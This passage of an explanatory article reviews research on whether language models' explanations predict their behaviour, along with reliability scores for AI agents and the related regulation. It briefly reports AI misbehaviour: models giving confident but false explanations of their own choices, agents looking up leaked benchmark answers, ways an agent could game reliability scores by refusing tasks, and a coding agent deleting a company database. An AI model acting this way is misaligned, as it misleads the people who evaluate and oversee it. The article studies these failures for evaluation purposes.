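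From each investigation, the researchers took claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged these claims first from the conversation alone and then with the model's explanation of its behaviour as well.

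The ordinary explanations of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not help observers predict the models' behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on more than 20,000 explanations from investigations. After training, the explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models often confidently named specific causes that were wrong. Weak observers had little other basis for their predictions, while strong ones could already judge many of the claims from the conversation and had more correct predictions that a wrong explanation could change.

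Training a model to answer yes or no when asked about the effect of an edit worked much better. Both models improved substantially and came close to the accuracy of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. To test whether the improvement came from self-knowledge, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a small advantage for models' own explanations, but its task involved writing an explanation rather than answering yes or no.

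### Does the choice of task explain the conflict?

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the more positive ones because they studied odd behaviour on open-ended prompts instead of classifications of structured records. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B was tested in both studies and its explanations had a normalised gain of 0.29 on the records and none on the conversations. However, it reasoned before answering only in the study of records.

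In the records, the normalised gain also varied widely by task. Averaged over models, it ranged from 0.43 for diabetes to 0.06 for the car dilemmas, where every Gemma 3 model's explanations made predictions worse. The researchers also tested questions about social stereotypes, using a language model to write the changed versions. The normalised gain there was 0.09 for Qwen3-32B and 0.03 for Gemma 3 27B, less than a third of each model's gain on the main datasets.

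However, the tasks differed in several ways. Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviour that had surprised the investigating model, so the obvious cause was less likely to be the real one. For example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was at the top of the list, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigating model moved the show to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The false claims were also ones that the investigating model had judged worth testing, so a plausible explanation could easily support them.

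The observers also started with less information for the records than for the conversations. They could read the model's whole response in the conversations, whereas for the records they saw only its answer to the original question, so the explanation was their first evidence of what mattered to that answer. Three tools that read the model's internal activations also did not improve predictions for the conversations, which suggests that it was hard for any method to add to what observers could learn from the conversation itself.

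The choice of task therefore seems to explain much of the conflict, but no experiment has yet separated these differences. One could do so by giving the same models and observers a random sample of ordinary conversations alongside the surprising ones. Until then, the positive results apply best to routine decisions about structured records. People may be more likely to ask for an explanation when a model does something strange, but Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit in such cases.

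### Observers that solve the task themselves

A language model acting as an observer can often predict another model's answer by answering the question itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using text classifiers such as one that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. The observers had up to 15 billion parameters, and the explanations included lists of concepts, highlighted words and written reasons.

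Some observers received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions. They still predicted its output correctly more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so an observer that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, an observer must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Apparently, many of the texts that misled the classifier also misled the observers.

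Adding explanations changed few predictions. The gains were small for three of the four observers, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did not show the same benefit. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave terms such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against that class, but both methods had the same average score, 0.712. Explicitly telling the observers to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

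An evaluator can block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", but explanations can then score well just by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues wrote dummy explanations that did only this and contained no information about how the classifier worked. These scored higher than every real explanation method.

As Poché and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not prove that the observers ignored the explanations. The explanations may have added little to the information the observers already had. The gains were clearest on a hard task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the observers could rely less on their own answers. The observers were also small models that did not reason before predicting, so stronger ones might behave differently.

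The simulatability gain subtracts a baseline to remove the direct credit for solving the task, but an explanation can still get credit for helping the observer solve it. The reading-comprehension results are especially open to this objection because another model's reasoning provided most of the benefit. The objection applies less to the medical and financial records, where the models were right only about 58% of the time, so finding the true answer would not have been a good way to predict their answers. Even there, observers could have relied on assumptions they shared with the models.

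Poché and colleagues recommend testing several observers, using tasks they can't easily solve from prior knowledge, and including more items that the explained model gets wrong. They also recommend always including a dummy explanation that only leaks the answer. Replacing each explanation with one from another model is also useful because it shows how much of the gain in prediction accuracy is specific to the explained model.

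### Choosing the changed questions

The result also depends on how the evaluator changes the questions. An observer can repeat the original answer if the new question is too similar to the original, but must know what else the model believes if it is too different. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives an example from Chen and colleagues' method, in which a model compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even an observer who understands the explanation perfectly has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. In a test on Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain fell steadily as the researchers allowed the records to differ in more features.

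Hong and Roth's earlier study compared seven ways of changing the same yes/no questions. For the weaker model observer, explanations usually helped most when the change replaced a key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car". For the stronger observer, changes of quantity, such as from "all birds" to "some birds", were among the most useful. Explanations raised people's scores by six points on questions that included extra facts, but changed them by between −2 and +1 points on questions that a language model had written freely. With only 100 predictions for each type, the human figures are too imprecise to rank the methods, but an evaluator who tried only one method could easily have reached a different conclusion about the same explanations.

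A test can also fail to show that explanations omit an important factor if none of the changes involve that factor. If the expense office tested System A only on pairs of domestic claims, the system's explanations could score well without ever mentioning currency, the one thing the clerk needs to know about. Using real records keeps the changed cases realistic, but they will seldom include rare combinations. An evaluator who is worried about a particular influence, such as currency or an applicant's sex, needs to add pairs that vary it and report their results separately, because an average over all pairs could hide the failure.

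## Combining the measures in one report

Someone choosing between two models needs several of these measures, preferably taken on the same tasks. A report can show them side by side or combine them into a single score. A single score is easier to use, but it depends on the weight given to each measure.

### HELM and its successors

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022, reported calibration alongside other measures. In each of 16 core scenarios, the researchers aimed to measure seven properties: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They managed 98 of the 112 combinations. Most earlier benchmarks measured accuracy on one set of tasks and left properties such as toxicity to separate tests. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI explained that measuring every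 property in the same scenarios makes trade-offs visible.

Later work under the HELM name was narrower. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), introduced a year after the original, is a "lightweight benchmark" of general capabilities. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) compares models by their mean score. The software can still compute measures beyond accuracy, but the project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026 (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*), and its maintainers no longer actively support research collaborations (Stanford CRFM, *Maintenance Mode Policy*).

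### The Princeton study of agents

Rabanser and colleagues revived the idea for AI agents. They chose four properties that safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power all test, and defined twelve measures for them.

| Group | Measures | Part in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | One third |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score | One third, from the Brier score alone |
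| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept after tool faults, format changes and rewording | One third |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, mildness of the violations | None (reported separately) |

They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that call for web browsing, running code or reading files. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

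Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The agents then attempted five rewordings of each task, which GPT-4o wrote to imitate hurried typing ("latest census pls"). In other runs, the researchers renamed data fields and changed date formats, or introduced faults into the agent's tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

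The fault test is milder than it sounds. It triggers a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the paper's pseudocode, the test software then retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls fail for good (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent making 20 calls per run would have no lasting fault in about 65% of runs. The confidence ratings are also limited because the agent gives them after finishing, so a low rating can prompt someone to check a refund but can't stop the agent from issuing it.

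### What the study found

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, using most models' confidence to decide which results to reject worked no better than rejecting them at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Trends on τ-bench are uncertain because each of its 26 tasks counts for almost 4% of the result.

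Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when tasks were reworded, but several still lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent on GAIA can read a reworded question slightly differently and run an entirely different web search, while τ-bench allows only a narrow set of actions. Faults and format changes had little effect, though for faults this may be partly because the test was mild. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

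Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the larger models having more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula may also contribute, since it gives an agent a perfect score on any task it fails every time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard gets 16.7% of tasks right, and this low accuracy alone guarantees it an outcome consistency of at least 0.44. Its actual score is 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15 agents.

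These are the current scores of five of the 15 agents:

| Place | Accuracy | Overall | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | AUROC | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
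| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Reliability rises slowly partly because even the worst agent scores 0.69, which leaves the overall score much less room to grow than accuracy has. Across all 15 agents, overall reliability and accuracy have a correlation of 0.92, and ten extra points of accuracy go with about 0.026 more reliability. So the overall score isn't independent of raw capability, though the four dimensions may be independent of it as concepts, as Rabanser and colleagues describe them.

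### How the weights affect the ranking

Equal weights don't give the three groups equal influence. Predictability scores run from 0.43 to 0.84, while robustness scores run only from 0.84 to 0.99. As a result, predictability accounts for about 70% of the variation in the overall score. The predictability score comes from the Brier score, which depends heavily on accuracy. This dependence explains much of the correlation.

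Princeton University uses only the Brier score because it already reflects both calibration and discrimination. The two measures of an agent's actions share one weight, since they would otherwise make up half of the consistency score. These choices avoid counting the same thing twice, but the Brier score can hide poor discrimination. The agent in third place has an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, and still scores 0.81 for predictability. It would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% confidence every time. By the same calculation, 12 of the 15 agents would have scored higher by giving their own average accuracy as their confidence on every task.

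If AUROC replaced the Brier score, the agent currently in third place would drop to joint eighth. It would tie with the agent currently in tenth place, which gets 27.6% of tasks right.

Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the expense office compares two agents:

| | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Equal weights | Half the weight on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
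| Agent P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Agent Q | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Agent P leads whenever consistency has more than 1.25 times the weight of predictability. Either ranking can be right, depending on how the office uses the agent. If the agent settles claims with no review, the office may care most that identical claims get identical decisions. If a clerk checks every claim on which the agent is unsure, the office needs to be able to rely on the agent's confidence, and Agent Q is the better choice.

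A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, objects that the study offers no principled way to choose weights for a particular use. The reviewer proposes a guide that would account for whether actions are reversible and whether a person oversees the agent, and asks whether correlated measures count the same strength twice. Rabanser and colleagues leave the weights to the user and advise looking at the individual measures that matter for the job instead of relying on the total.

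They keep safety out of the total because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But their safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. A buyer needs the number of violations at each level of severity, which the paper also plots.

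### A single score and a profile of bands

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, go further towards a single number. Their Composite Reliability Score (CRS) is the plain average of three parts:

$$C = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{ECE}}{\text{ECE}_{\max}}\right) \qquad R = 1-\frac{\text{average drop in accuracy}}{\text{average accuracy}} \qquad U = \frac{\text{AUROC}-0.5}{0.5}$$

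Here $\text{ECE}_{\max}$ is the highest ECE among the models compared, and the drop in accuracy is the one caused by typos, paraphrases and deliberately misleading word changes. Of the ten open models tested on five sets of questions, Mistral-8x22B scored highest, at 0.81, and Falcon-7B lowest, at 0.52.

The calibration score is relative to the worst model, so adding a model to the comparison can change the other models' scores. Falcon-7B had the highest ECE, 0.062, so its calibration score is 0. Adding a model with an ECE of 0.124 would raise Falcon's calibration score to 0.5 and its total by 0.17, even though Falcon's answers would be the same.

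The published figures also don't match the formulas. Mistral-8x22B had an ECE of 0.031, or 0.025 after recalibration, so its calibration score should be 0.50 or 0.60, but the table lists 0.91. Falcon-7B's three listed component scores average 0.31, but its published combined score is 0.52. Mistral-7B's average 0.58, but its published combined score is 0.63. Correcting that score would move Mistral-7B from the "moderate" tier to the "low" one.

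Salla and colleagues tried two other sets of weights and report that the order of the top three and bottom three models stayed the same. No weights could have changed the order of the bottom three, because they rank in the same order on every part of the score. The tiers are harder to defend, because the score leaves out accuracy. A total of 0.8 or more is supposed to mean that a model needs only minimal supervision, but a model that is usually wrong could reach that tier if its confidence was well calibrated and rewording had little effect on it.

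*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of eight dimensions instead of a total score: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Each measure keeps its own scale, and a fixed rule converts the result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). Anyone who wants a weighted total must declare and justify the weights before scoring. This would stop an evaluator from picking weights that favour a preferred model, though it wouldn't settle which weights are right.

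Three vetoes override the bands. If at least 40% of a benchmark's items may have been in the training data, its result doesn't count. An agent that breaks a safety rule in at least 20% of its steps gets 0 for safety. An agent that asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions gets at most 1 for oversight.

Some of the bands below these limits are generous. An agent that breaks a safety rule in 15% of its steps rates as "adequate", and one that does so in 4% rates as "excellent". If violations were independent, the second agent would break a rule at least once in 56% of 20-step tasks. The default abstention rule gives the top band to a model that declines 10% to 30% of uncertain cases, so a model that declined them all would score worse. Raza and colleagues have not yet applied the framework to real systems. They say that this is the essential next step and that the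 thresholds need adjusting for each use.

Neither Princeton's twelve measures nor the CRS covers explanations. Raza and colleagues include understandable, evidence-based explanations in their definition of transparency, but the only transparency measure they specify for language models is ECE. A model could therefore rank first on any of these while giving false reasons for its answers. Adding simulatability gain or the rate at which a model acknowledges hints would help, but both depend on the observer or judge, so a common report would have to use the same one for every model.

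### Does higher accuracy make reliability scores unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that raising accuracy is not enough, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and two equally accurate agents can still fail in different ways. They accept that accuracy would be enough if a model were always right, since it would then also be consistent and could correctly state 100% confidence every time.

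The dashboard gives each side some support. Accuracy predicts the overall score well, so a buyer who knows an agent's accuracy learns little more from its overall score. The separate measures are more informative. For example, the agents in second and third place have almost the same accuracy, but the second-place agent is more consistent (0.84 against 0.77) and better at distinguishing its successes from its failures (an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.54).

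The accuracy required depends on the work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, put the threshold for unsupervised work with high stakes at 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that handled 100,000 claims would make 1,000 errors at 99% accuracy, 100 at 99.9% and one at 99.999%.

The post also concedes that reliability may not be improving slowly in absolute terms. A straight line through the preprint's results would reach 100% in three years. Rabanser and colleagues reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their expectation is a guess rather than a result of the study. None of the 15 models is newer than May 2026.

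Researchers also have yet to show that the scores predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues match their measures to known failures, including a coding agent's deletion of a company's database and a New York City chatbot's illegal advice to businesses. They conclude that testing could have revealed each weakness beforehand. That is plausible, but they matched the measures to the failures in hindsight and did not run their tests on those systems.

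### Gaming the measures

Once buyers compare published scores, developers have a reason to raise them. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could optimise the scores without fixing the underlying failures, which would create a false sense of security.

Under Rabanser and colleagues' formulas, an agent could easily raise its overall score without solving any more tasks. If the agent in last place stated 17% confidence for every task, its predictability would rise from 0.43 to 0.86 and its overall score from 0.69 to 0.83, moving it up to seventh place. In an extreme case, an agent could solve one very easy task every time, immediately refuse all the others, and report its confidence accurately. It would get nearly full marks for consistency, predictability and robustness with an accuracy below 1%. Anyone who publishes the overall score should therefore print accuracy beside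 it, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend.

Leaked answers can also inflate scores without the developer intending it. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA software, they found that agents could open a file with the correct answers. Some folder names revealed which benchmark was in use, and many agents went straight to websites that had copies of the answers. Princeton University reports that the researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocked common sites that host copies. An agent that looks up an answer will probably find it again on the next run and express high confidence in it, so such leaks can raise consistency and predictability as well as accuracy.

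Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variants of their tasks, repeated testing over time, and treating good scores as necessary but not sufficient for deployment. They also fixed their list of measures before running the experiments, which kept them from choosing measures that suited their hypothesis. A developer could still train a model to do well on the list. Raza and colleagues would require evaluators to submit their evidence and would have independent evaluators rerun 2% of submissions. They admit that rerunning so few submissions reduces the conflict of interest in self-evaluation but doesn't remove it.

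### What official texts require

In the United States, the main official text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023 for voluntary use. It lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which include being valid, reliable, explainable and interpretable. It recommends that organisations select suitable measures and document the results, but doesn't prescribe ECE, the Brier score or any test of explanations. Raza and colleagues observe that such governance frameworks typically don't provide a unified set of measures.

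NIST's newer guidance on benchmarks is more technical. Its 2026 statistical report covers how to estimate accuracy and the uncertainty around it. This guidance is also voluntary, so no one has to report calibration or consistency.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that existing frameworks do not fully address the risks from agents that are unreliable even when nobody has attacked them. It asks NIST for standard protocols for repeated runs, changed inputs and confidence ratings, and for guidance that links the required reliability to how an agent is used. Safety engineering already has such rules. Aviation, for example, aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

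Articles 13 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act set legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

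Neither article names a measure. A provider must declare accuracy metrics but can choose which ones. The articles don't specifically require a calibration score, the agreement rate across repeated runs or a test of whether explanations are faithful.

These duties also do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under other EU safety laws.

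According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, lawmakers postponed the rules so that the necessary standards and support measures would be ready first. Those standards could still name particular measures of calibration, consistency or explainability.
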